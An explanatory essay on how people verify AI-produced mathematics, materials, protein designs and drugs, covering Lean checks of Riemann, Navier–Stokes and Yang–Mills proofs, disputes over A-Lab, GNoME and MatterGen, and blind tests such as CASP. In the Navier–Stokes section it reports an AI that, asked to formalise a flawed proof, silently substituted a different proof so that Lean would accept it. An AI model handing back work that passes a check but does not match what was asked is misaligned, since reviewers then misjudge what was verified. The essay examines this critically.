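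A person can prove something true but irrelevant by formalizing the wrong statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example of someone writing a complicated formula and naming it TheRiemannHypothesis. Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well over a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit what Claude could prove.

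In words, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not a negative even integer, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Small changes to this statement would matter a great deal. It would be false without the exception for negative even integers, since the function is zero at −2. If it covered only real numbers, it would be true, but proving it would be no achievement, because mathematicians have long known that the function has no other real zeros. The condition that s is not 1 looks odd to a number theorist, but it is there because the ordinary zeta function has no value at 1. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention.

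**Code that compiles.** Lean changes quickly, and a file that works with one version may fail with the next. An author might also leave the file containing the main theorem out of the build, and Lean would then report no errors because it would not have checked that file. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library without errors and obtained the same export file, which contains the full raw proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that one rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes exactly. Everyone who then ran a checker could be confident of checking the same proof.

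Lean lets authors redefine almost anything, including the natural numbers and the symbols for arithmetic, so a library could end with a line that looks exactly like Mathlib's statement but means something else. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, which keeps Alpöge's code from affecting its meaning. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem in his library, and both found them identical. One of the tools, comparator, also compares every definition that the two statements use, directly or indirectly.

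The proof could still be invalid because of a hidden "sorry", an extra axiom, a theorem that never went through the kernel, or a bug in the kernel itself. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks, showing that the library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several checkers accepted the exported proof, a file with no code that could run and interfere with them.

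HeadTopics reports that a checker called nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the whole export, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five of the 175,187 modules because they needed more steps than its limit allowed, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. By 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted every module separately, and Sutherland was still running two further checks with it.

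The five theorems extend the original hypothesis to the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. They don't cover wider families. As of 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The wait gives readers time to find gaps in a proof, which matters less when half a dozen programs have checked it completely. It also gives people time to work out who deserves credit.

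### What several kernels add, and what they cannot

Lean's kernel is small, but it has had faults. The Xena Project post links to an August 2026 post-mortem on a soundness bug, a fault that could let a kernel accept a false theorem. People wanted more than one kernel to check the Riemann proof because separately written kernels are unlikely to share such a bug.

Extra kernels do not protect against a mistake in the logic, because they all implement the same one. If that logic allowed someone to prove a falsehood, every correctly written kernel would accept the proof.

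Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, deal with this more directly. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The guarantee is "relative to set theory", meaning it holds as long as the usual axioms of set theory are sound. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, so anyone who doubts the Riemann proof on these grounds has to doubt much other mathematics too.

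The check still relies on con-leche having been compiled correctly and on the computer having run it correctly, and Lean's manual points out that comparator might have faults of its own. These risks are real but much less worrying than the ones Hales's referees faced. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt as judging the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" although no human yet understood it.

None of this would catch an error in the formal statement. If Mathlib's version had mistakenly been about real numbers, any kernel would still have accepted the proof.

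### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

Alpöge released only code. OpenAI's release of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September seems more helpful. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in a finite time, and OpenAI's model proved that it can. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* lists a paper for people to read and a formalisation in Lean among the released material. Lean checked the formalisation but not the paper, although readers could easily assume that it had checked both.

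Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that it had not, because of how AI systems turn written proofs into Lean. The system writes code and revises it until Lean reports no errors. It succeeds once Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, but nothing in this procedure tests whether that proof follows the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

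They illustrate this with a small theorem: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT this proof: the polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²; both factors are non-negative for x ≥ −1, so p(x) is too.

The theorem is true, but almost everything in that proof is wrong. When x is 0, the supposed factorisation gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. The right factorisation comes from grouping the terms:

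x³ − x² − x + 1 = x²(x − 1) − (x − 1) = (x² − 1)(x − 1) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

So the double root is at 1. A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, which proves the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the bad argument as a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT instead found the correct roots and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. A student who checked only whether the "translation" compiled would conclude that the original homework was right. In another example, the researchers supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT replaced it with a different correct proof.

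A faithful formalisation is a formal text with the same meaning as the ordinary text it translates. OpenAI's Lean code is not a faithful formalisation of its paper. One lemma in the paper concerns functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. An operation N takes a function's rate of change in one fixed direction. The lemma considers the result of reversing N on a function F, and bounds the first m derivatives of that result in terms of the derivatives of F. In the paper, controlling m + 4 derivatives of F is enough, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5.

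The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. A function on a torus is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. Reversing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, while each extra derivative of F that one controls shrinks the bound by a factor of the same size. Four extra derivatives therefore leave

(1 + |k|)⁻⁴ × (1 + |k|) = (1 + |k|)⁻³

In two dimensions, the sum of such terms over all frequencies is finite whenever the power is greater than 2, so 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary theorem that was set up for a power of 4, so it needs one more derivative.

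By this calculation the paper's bound looks right, and Lean confirmed a weaker one. The weaker bound was enough for the final theorem, but someone who wanted to use the paper's lemma in their own work could not cite the Lean code as evidence for it.

Bastounis and colleagues found a bigger mismatch in a later step, which bounds the effect of pressure. There the formal and written proofs use different methods and reach different bounds, and neither bound directly implies the other. The written proof relies on a published theorem about certain integral operators. The Lean proof uses an easier fact instead, which introduces an extra term.

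These findings don't cast doubt on the result. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would be good news about the theorem, but the paper would have no more support than any other long paper that nobody has refereed. This matters because people will learn the ideas from the paper, not the code.

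### What the impossibility theorem covers

The same article contains a theorem that, stated informally, faithful translation by AI is harder than any computational problem. This summary is alarming, and it is easy to read too much into it.

The theorem concerns ambiguity in mathematical text. Suppose a text says "let n be the number of steps that program P takes before it stops". The phrase names a number only if P stops, so a translator must know whether P stops to understand the text. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving ambiguities can be even harder than this halting problem. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how many alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" they involve. The halting problem is near the bottom, while resolving ambiguities can rank arbitrarily high.

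So no algorithm can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text. The theorem is about translating whole texts, including their definitions and arguments, and doesn't affect the checking of formal proofs. It also doesn't show that any particular text is impossible to translate. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, even though no method works for all programs. Most mathematical papers contain nothing as awkward as the phrase about P. The same limit applies to people who translate by a fixed procedure.

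When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes lemma, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes. They still had to read both proofs to confirm this, a check they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. AI may make mismatches much quicker to find, but a search that finds none does not prove that there are none.

### The Yang–Mills committee

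OpenAI handled its next Millennium Prize result differently. Physicists describe the strong nuclear force, among others, with equations based on Yang–Mills theory. Solving the prize problem requires proving both that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI's announcement of 26 October, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), dates the written proof of existence to 9 September and the Lean version to 16 October. The company did not publish either at first, but gave both to a committee of five physicists chaired by David Gross.

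The committee had a written proof of 1,147 pages and about a million lines of Lean. It did not try to referee the written proof line by line, and its members wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They concentrated on the statement of the formal theorem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they checked whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November.

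That took 15 days, compared with one day for the Riemann hypothesis, although the Lean code was about 17 times shorter. It took longer because the physicists had to decide whether a new set of formal definitions really described Yang–Mills theory, whereas Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had approved.

They were right to be careful. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak". It did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A claim that some theory has properties A, B and C can be true because a much simpler theory has them, so the list of properties has to be long enough to rule out the simpler theories. A kernel would have accepted the weaker theorem anyway. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's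 proof passed them.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction. Mint traces the techniques to Tadeusz Balaban, who developed them in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that with "ten Balabans" mathematicians would have finished the job by the 1990s. He called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work.

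Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes that OpenAI solved half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the problem's official text, by Witten and Arthur Jaffe, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the author also establishes properties of the limit. Physicists approximate the theory on a grid of points and then make the grid finer. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, but it may show very little about that limit. Woit thinks OpenAI proved this kind of existence.

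Jaffe helped write the rules and sat on the committee that accepted the result, which is some reason to trust the committee's reading of them. This doesn't settle the matter, because the text of the rules is public and Woit quotes it fairly. The two sides disagree about how much a construction must establish to count as "existence". Lean has checked the theorem itself, so its validity doesn't depend on this dispute.

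Woit and others also objected that the committee kept the proof secret while it worked. The committee replied that the weak first theorem and the missing credit were good reasons for a short, fixed delay, but conceded that a group that applies such a policy should not also set it. On 25 November it released everything it still had, marked as unassessed. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* notes that the 1,147 pages cover two further theories that include matter particles, and that the committee's assessments of these are far from complete. Anyone who reads that the committee approved "the proof" therefore needs to know which theorem it approved.

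### What people still have to judge

Checking a formal statement and its definitions is harder than it sounds, because a statement can be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. If an author defines a class of objects with contradictory conditions, Lean will accept a proof of any statement about all its members, and a reader might think the theorem is important without noticing that the class is empty.

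People can test a definition by using it to prove things they already know. Loeffler and Stoll's project proved Dirichlet's theorem, which is that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15 contains infinitely many primes if its first term and step have no common factor. The proof would probably have failed if their definitions of the functions involved had been badly wrong. The Yang–Mills committee's stronger tests served a similar purpose. But choosing the tests takes someone who knows how the subject ought to behave. Lean experts could not have chosen the tests for Yang–Mills theory alone, and most physicists cannot read Lean.

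People also have to decide whether the theorem deserves the description its authors give it, whether a paper published alongside the code presents the same argument, and whose earlier work made the theorem possible. A kernel checks only the formal proof, so it can't settle these questions or test a press release's claim of a "completion of the Standard Model".

Finally, someone has to make sure the checks take place. About 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with some Lean code. Xena Project reports that three papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error. But it warns that for many of the papers with Lean code, nobody had yet systematically run the tests that the Riemann proof passed within a day.

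## Testing compounds and designs that theory does not explain

A proof assistant can check a proof as soon as someone has written it down, but chemists have to make a compound before they can test it, and then work out what they made. The first big disputes about materials proposed by AI systems were mostly about that last step.

### The tests a compound has to pass

Suppose an AI system proposes a new ceramic for batteries without explaining why lithium ions should move through it quickly. Chemists would first calculate whether the ceramic is likely to be stable. To do this, they need to compare the energy released when its elements combine with the energy the same atoms would release by forming something else. If forming the ceramic releases 1.0 electronvolts per atom, and forming a mixture of two known compounds from the same atoms releases 1.1, the ceramic will tend to turn into the mixture.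 A model can therefore predict the energy released by forming a compound well and still be wrong about whether the compound is stable. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) designed their tests in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* to account for this.

A laboratory then makes the ceramic, confirms that it is the intended one and measures how well it conducts. Other laboratories repeat the work. A drug also has to go through animal studies and clinical trials. Every step relies on some theory, but seldom on a theory of why the compound works:

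| Step | What researchers rely on | Must they know why the compound works? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting stability or binding | Quantum mechanics, or a model trained on known compounds | No |
| Making the compound | The chemistry of the ingredients | No |
| Identifying the product | How crystals and molecules scatter X-rays, and a record of known compounds | No |
| Measuring a property | How the instrument works | No |
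| Replication | Knowing which conditions to copy | Usually not |
| Animal studies | Reasons to think the animal resembles people in the relevant way | Partly |
| Clinical trials | Statistics, and agreement on which outcome matters | Not for the patients in the trial, but it helps with everyone else |

### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, carried out several of these steps with very little human help. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays, while machine-learning models chose the recipes and interpreted the measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

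A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged. To identify a powder, researchers calculate the pattern that a suspected structure would produce and adjust the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match does not prove that the suspected structure is correct, because the powder may be a mixture and different structures can produce very similar patterns.

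The A-Lab's targets were harder to evaluate because in many solids, two kinds of metal atom share the same positions at random. Standard calculations cannot represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel, so they assign each metal its own fixed positions. The result is an ordered version of the compound, which a database may list as a new material even if chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

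Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They counted 36 claimed successes and found problems with 35:

- For 24, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing showed that the product was ordered.
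- For 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly.
- For 8, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
- Three compounds were already in the main database of known crystals.

Some products had more than one problem. Mg₃NiO₄, which the team obtained after regrinding and reheating the powder by hand, is a good example of how Leeman and colleagues reasoned. If magnesium and nickel had taken separate positions, as predicted, the pattern would have had an extra peak at about 21°, and it had none. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also pointed to an ordinary mixture. The unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a random mixture its width falls between the two in proportion to how much there is of each. The structure fitted to the product had a width of 4.203, which gives a nickel share of

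(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

So about a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel, as the formula requires. The laboratory had made a material with the right composition, but chemists had been studying such mixtures for years.

For some targets, X-rays could not show whether the predicted compound had been made. Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ was supposed to have tin and antimony in separate positions. These elements are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so this ordered version and a disordered one, in which they share positions, have nearly identical diffraction patterns. Leeman and colleagues chose the known, disordered compound because it explained the data without assuming anything new. That is a good reason not to announce a discovery, but it doesn't prove that the ordered version was absent.

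Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to early criticism in December 2023 by posting extra data that he said confirmed the results, according to Chemistry World (2024). He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, but it does not support the claim that the materials were new.

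In a correction published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026, *Author Correction*) said they had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They had also reanalysed the patterns by hand, with reviewers checking the work, and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, though not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues had counted. They classed the other four as inconclusive and dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The original paper's title, which had been *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now refers to "inorganic materials".

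The corrected paper counts a product as a success whether it is ordered or disordered, so Leeman and colleagues' most common objection no longer applies. The critics were right about novelty, but the corrected claim that the laboratory usually made roughly what it set out to make is much easier to defend.

None of the mistakes involved results too strange for people to understand. Deciding whether a material is new requires comparing it with what chemists already know, using accepted concepts such as disorder, even if nobody can explain what the material does.

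### Predicted crystals and the meaning of "new"

The same problem affected a much larger set of predictions. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, its system for predicting inorganic crystals, had found 2.2 million structures, of which about 380,000 were stable. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found little evidence that the predictions included compounds that were at once credible, novel and useful.

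Cheetham and Seshadri suspected that GNoME had given separate positions to elements whose atoms would mix in practice. For example, it placed terbium and samarium in different positions in one crystal, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. The underlying calculations are for absolute zero, but chemists make most inorganic compounds in hot furnaces, where heat favours disorder. Separating the atoms usually makes a crystal less symmetrical, so they compared the symmetries of the predicted crystals with those of known ones. The four most common symmetry types among GNoME's stable structures all lacked a centre of symmetry and made up about a third of the list. Among known crystals, only one such type was in the top 24, and it accounted for about 1%.

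Nearly 42,000 of the stable structures, or about 11%, were also unlikely to be useful because they contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium. A tonne of ore yields less than a milligram of actinium.

Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for each. This is only weak evidence that the list has few new structures. If a quarter of the entries, more than 95,000 crystals, had completely new structures, a random sample of ten would still miss them all about 6% of the time. An entry can also be a new compound even if its structure is familiar.

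In *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, 404 Media reported that Google DeepMind stood by its claims. The company said scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. The first point is good evidence that many predictions are credible, and Cheetham and Seshadri themselves thought the general approach was sound. But neither point resolves the objection about atoms that would not stay in separate places.

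Later systems have had the same problem. In January 2025 Microsoft introduced MatterGen, which generates crystals with requested properties. To show that it worked, its developers made one of its proposals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) shows that the product has the same structure as an oxide that chemists first described in 1971, which was in MatterGen's reference data. The two descriptions looked different partly because one was rotated by 90°.

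Juelsholt also finds an error in the analysis of the X-ray pattern. In the developers' model, the atoms did not vibrate at all, which is physically impossible. With realistic vibrations, the estimated amount of leftover chromium oxide rose from 2% to 10%, and the main product turned out to be even closer to the known compound.

The exact composition MatterGen proposed had never appeared in the literature. But tantalum and chromium can mix in continuously varying proportions, so any small change in their ratio gives a new composition. Juelsholt would count a new composition as a discovery only if it opened up an unexplored region or had better properties. The goal was a material that is hard to compress, but MatterGen's oxide resisted compression slightly less than the known one (169 gigapascals against 181). However, Juelsholt found no other published MatterGen prediction that matched a known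 compound, except for some iron-based oxides that MatterGen's developers had already flagged as probably disordered.

Molecules are usually easier to identify than inorganic solids. Susan Latturner of Florida State University told Chemistry World that changing a molecule's composition alters its crystal structure and properties in obvious ways, whereas atoms in an inorganic solid can replace one another without much visible change. Researchers who make a drug or a protein are therefore more likely to know what they have made, but finding out what it will do in a living body is harder.

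### Proteins that bind

OpenAI tested its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 on the first part of that question by asking it to design minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), the model used only reasoning and code, but specialised models helped supply the amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to test.

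Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 candidate proteins against five targets, and 35 (10.9%) bound. Of these hits, 18 were for the immune signalling protein IL-17A and only one was for a protein called TrkA. If the test wrongly reported binding once in every 100 candidates, it would produce about three false hits. That could not explain all 35 hits, but it could easily explain the one for TrkA, so that result needs repeating more than the others do.

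The model did much better when it started from a protein that already worked. When OpenAI asked it to redesign the parts of six small antibodies that bind their target, 128 of 182 redesigns (70%) still bound. For three new protein shapes, 14 of 107 sequences (13%) bound.

A hit rate of 11% is hard to judge. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher rates, but hit rates depend on how strictly researchers filter candidates first and what they count as binding. Since other models did some of the filtering, it is also unclear how much of the success was due to GPT-6.2. A fairer comparison would put shapes from several sources through the same filters and laboratory test.

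UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI points out that two sequences for one new shape differed in 44 positions and both showed signs of binding, which makes simple copying less likely. Anyone judging what the model can do on an unfamiliar problem needs to know whether its proteins are original, though this would hardly matter to a patient helped by one.

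None of these tests required an explanation of why a protein binds. They also provide little evidence that a protein would work as a medicine, since it can attach to a target without changing what the target does. In *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*, Kasanmascheff notes that OpenAI would still have to find out how selectively the proteins bind, how stable they are and what biological effects they have.

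### From animals to patients

Animal studies need more theory than binding tests do, because researchers have to decide which animals are similar enough to people. Thalidomide, which doctors prescribed for morning sickness in the late 1950s, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, but it usually doesn't harm the pups of pregnant mice. Scientists later traced much of the difference to a small variation in one protein. Without such knowledge, a safe result in mice is hard to interpret. Testing several species helps, but if the results conflict, researchers still have to decide which species best predicts the effect in people.

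Rentosertib has gone further in testing than most AI-designed drugs. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. One Insilico program identified the protein TNIK as a possible driver of the scarring, and a second designed molecules to block it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the drug's first trial in patients with the disease. Researchers randomly assigned 71 people in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks.

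The trial's main purpose was to assess safety. Fifteen of the 18 people on the highest once-daily dose had at least one adverse event, compared with 12 of the 17 on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the highest once-daily dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

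These results are promising but uncertain. The difference between the groups is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of −11 to 248 ml, which includes zero. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. A larger, longer trial could determine whether the drug works, even if the theory about TNIK is wrong.

An AI system found rentosertib's target and designed the molecule, but any lung specialist can follow the reason for expecting the drug to work. Rentosertib is therefore not an example of a drug that nobody can explain.

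### Treatments without a known mechanism

Medicine has long accepted drugs without a theory of how they work. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton demonstrated ether in a Boston operating theatre, and surgeons were soon using it widely. They did not need a theory or even a large trial, because the effect was huge, began within minutes and wore off afterwards. Anaesthetists still measure the strength of a gas without a theory of consciousness, using the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts them.

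Rare harms were much harder to see. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old English girl, died after inhaling chloroform so that a doctor could remove a toenail. Someone who knew how chloroform affected the heart might have expected the danger, but without that knowledge doctors have to watch a great many patients to find it. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 people given it in a trial will die from it.

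The use of lithium to treat mania began with a mistaken theory. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that something in the urine of people with mania was poisoning them. While testing this on guinea pigs, he used a lithium salt because it dissolved well, and noticed that the animals became calm. In 1949 he reported that lithium had helped ten patients with mania. Later controlled trials confirmed the effect, though nobody has yet fully explained it. The effective dose is close to a poisonous one, so doctors monitor the level of lithium in patients' blood. Experience has shown which levels are harmful, so doctors can prescribe lithium safely without fully understanding how it works.

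French doctors began using metformin for diabetes in 1957 without knowing how it worked. In the 1970s many countries withdrew phenformin, a closely related drug, because it sometimes caused a fatal build-up of lactic acid. Regulators could not be sure whether metformin would do the same, because nobody understood either drug well enough. Years of use in Europe suggested that the danger was much smaller with metformin, and the United States approved it in 1994. Four years later, a British trial in overweight people with diabetes found that those assigned to metformin had a death rate 36% lower than those treated mainly with diet.

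American regulators require evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not an explanation of how. If nobody knows the mechanism, the prescribing information has to say so, and doctors still prescribe such drugs. Heidari and Mohseni propose a similar labelling rule for AI-found results.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Some philosophers think medicine relies on mechanisms more than these examples suggest. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that to establish that one thing causes another, scientists normally need evidence both that the cause affects how often the effect occurs and that a mechanism links the two. Philosophers call this the Russo–Williamson thesis.

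The case for using both correlations and mechanisms as evidence is that each makes up for weaknesses in the other. A correlation may be due to chance, or to a third factor that causes both things. Evidence of a mechanism makes these explanations less likely. But a real mechanism may have no overall effect because other mechanisms in the body cancel it out, so researchers also have to check that the outcome changes.

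People often cite a 2001 trial to defend the demand for mechanisms. Leonard Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 people who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections four to ten years earlier, and someone then said a prayer for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Both differences were statistically significant, but hardly anyone concluded that prayer can change the past.

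The claim that prayer works backwards in time was very improbable before the trial. This is a better explanation of the trial's failure to establish a cause than the one supporters of the thesis can give, that no mechanism could connect the prayers to the fevers. Improbability comes in degrees, so an unexplained new painkiller, which is far more plausible than backwards-acting prayer, needs much less evidence.

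A trial of heart drugs shows why a convincing explanation cannot replace a test. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of them with placebo, 63 of 755 people on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but they also made some patients' hearts more likely to stop. The result is consistent with Russo and Williamson's thesis, which requires both kinds of evidence.

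Anaesthesia and lithium look like counterexamples to the thesis. Its defenders reply that scientists need evidence only that some mechanism exists, and don't have to know how it works. People who watched patients fall asleep under ether, for example, did not doubt that it was acting on their bodies. Phyllis Illari's *Mechanistic Evidence* (2011) also distinguishes what evidence is about from the method that produced it, so a clinical trial can be evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence that a treatment makes a difference.

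This reply saves the thesis but makes it much less demanding. If a large, careful trial rules out chance and bias, the drug must be affecting patients somehow, so the trial provides both kinds of evidence. Critics such as Jeremy Howick, in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011), argue that good comparative studies can be enough to show that a treatment works. Russo and Williamson, on this weaker reading, need not disagree with these critics about an AI-designed drug that has passed several such trials. A stronger reading, which requires knowing the details of the mechanism, would imply that doctors do not yet know that lithium treats mania, which is very hard to believe.

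Knowing the mechanism matters more when doctors want to treat people unlike those in the trial. But relying on a mechanism raises a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To use a mechanism found in mice to predict what will happen in people, researchers must know that people have the same mechanism. If they had to study the whole mechanism in people first, they would no longer need the mice. Steel argues that they can often compare only the stages where the two species are likely to differ.

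The same approach can help within a single species. Suppose trials have shown that a new drug works but excluded anyone taking a common blood thinner. If researchers know that the same liver enzyme breaks down both drugs, they can predict that taking the two together may be dangerous, even if they don't know why the new drug works.

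## Judging models that predict without explaining

Chemists can measure a compound before anyone relies on it, but people mostly have to judge a predictive model by its record on other cases.

### Held-out and blind tests

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which pneumonia patients will need intensive care. To run a held-out test, its researchers would:

1. Choose a measure of success, such as the percentage of patients the model classifies correctly.
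2. Set aside some patients' records as a test set, which nobody looks at.
3. Train several versions of the model on most of the other records, and use the rest to choose the best version.
4. Run that version once on the test set, and compare its score with that of a simple rule, such as predicting intensive care for everyone over 75.

The test set shows whether the model has learned something general or has only memorised its training data. But it becomes less informative each time researchers reuse it. If they tested 100 models on 100 patients and every model guessed at random, the average model would get 50 right, but the best would probably get 62 or 63.

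Information can also leak from the test set into the training data, for instance when a patient who was admitted twice appears in both. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers (*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, 2023).

A blind test makes both mistakes much harder, because the people making the predictions cannot see the answers. Either someone else keeps the answers secret or nobody knows them yet.

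### The protein-structure contest

Biologists have held a blind test of protein-structure prediction, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to determine a structure give the organisers its sequence (CASP, 2026). Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors later compare them with the experimental results. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, and laboratories must keep their structures secret until the predictions are in.

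Scientists usually score a prediction for a single protein by averaging the percentages of its amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. If these were 60%, 80%, 96% and 100%, the score would be 84. In 2020 AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4, and scientists regarded anything above about 90 as comparable with an experiment. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

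By 2024 the original problem was almost solved. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors got the overall fold of every target right, but still had trouble with irregular regions and with proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain.

For the 2026 round, the organisers therefore looked for harder problems. As a rule of thumb, CASP told laboratories that a structure was probably too easy if AlphaFold3 could already produce a good model of it. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the 2026 scores do not show how often a biologist who looks up an ordinary protein will get a good structure.

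Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of an international protein structure prediction competition. These included single proteins and immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target. The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects the best of their candidate structures. It beat its rivals, but its structures may still not have been accurate enough to use. Immune complexes had been a major area of failure in earlier rounds, so even the best entry could often be wrong about them.

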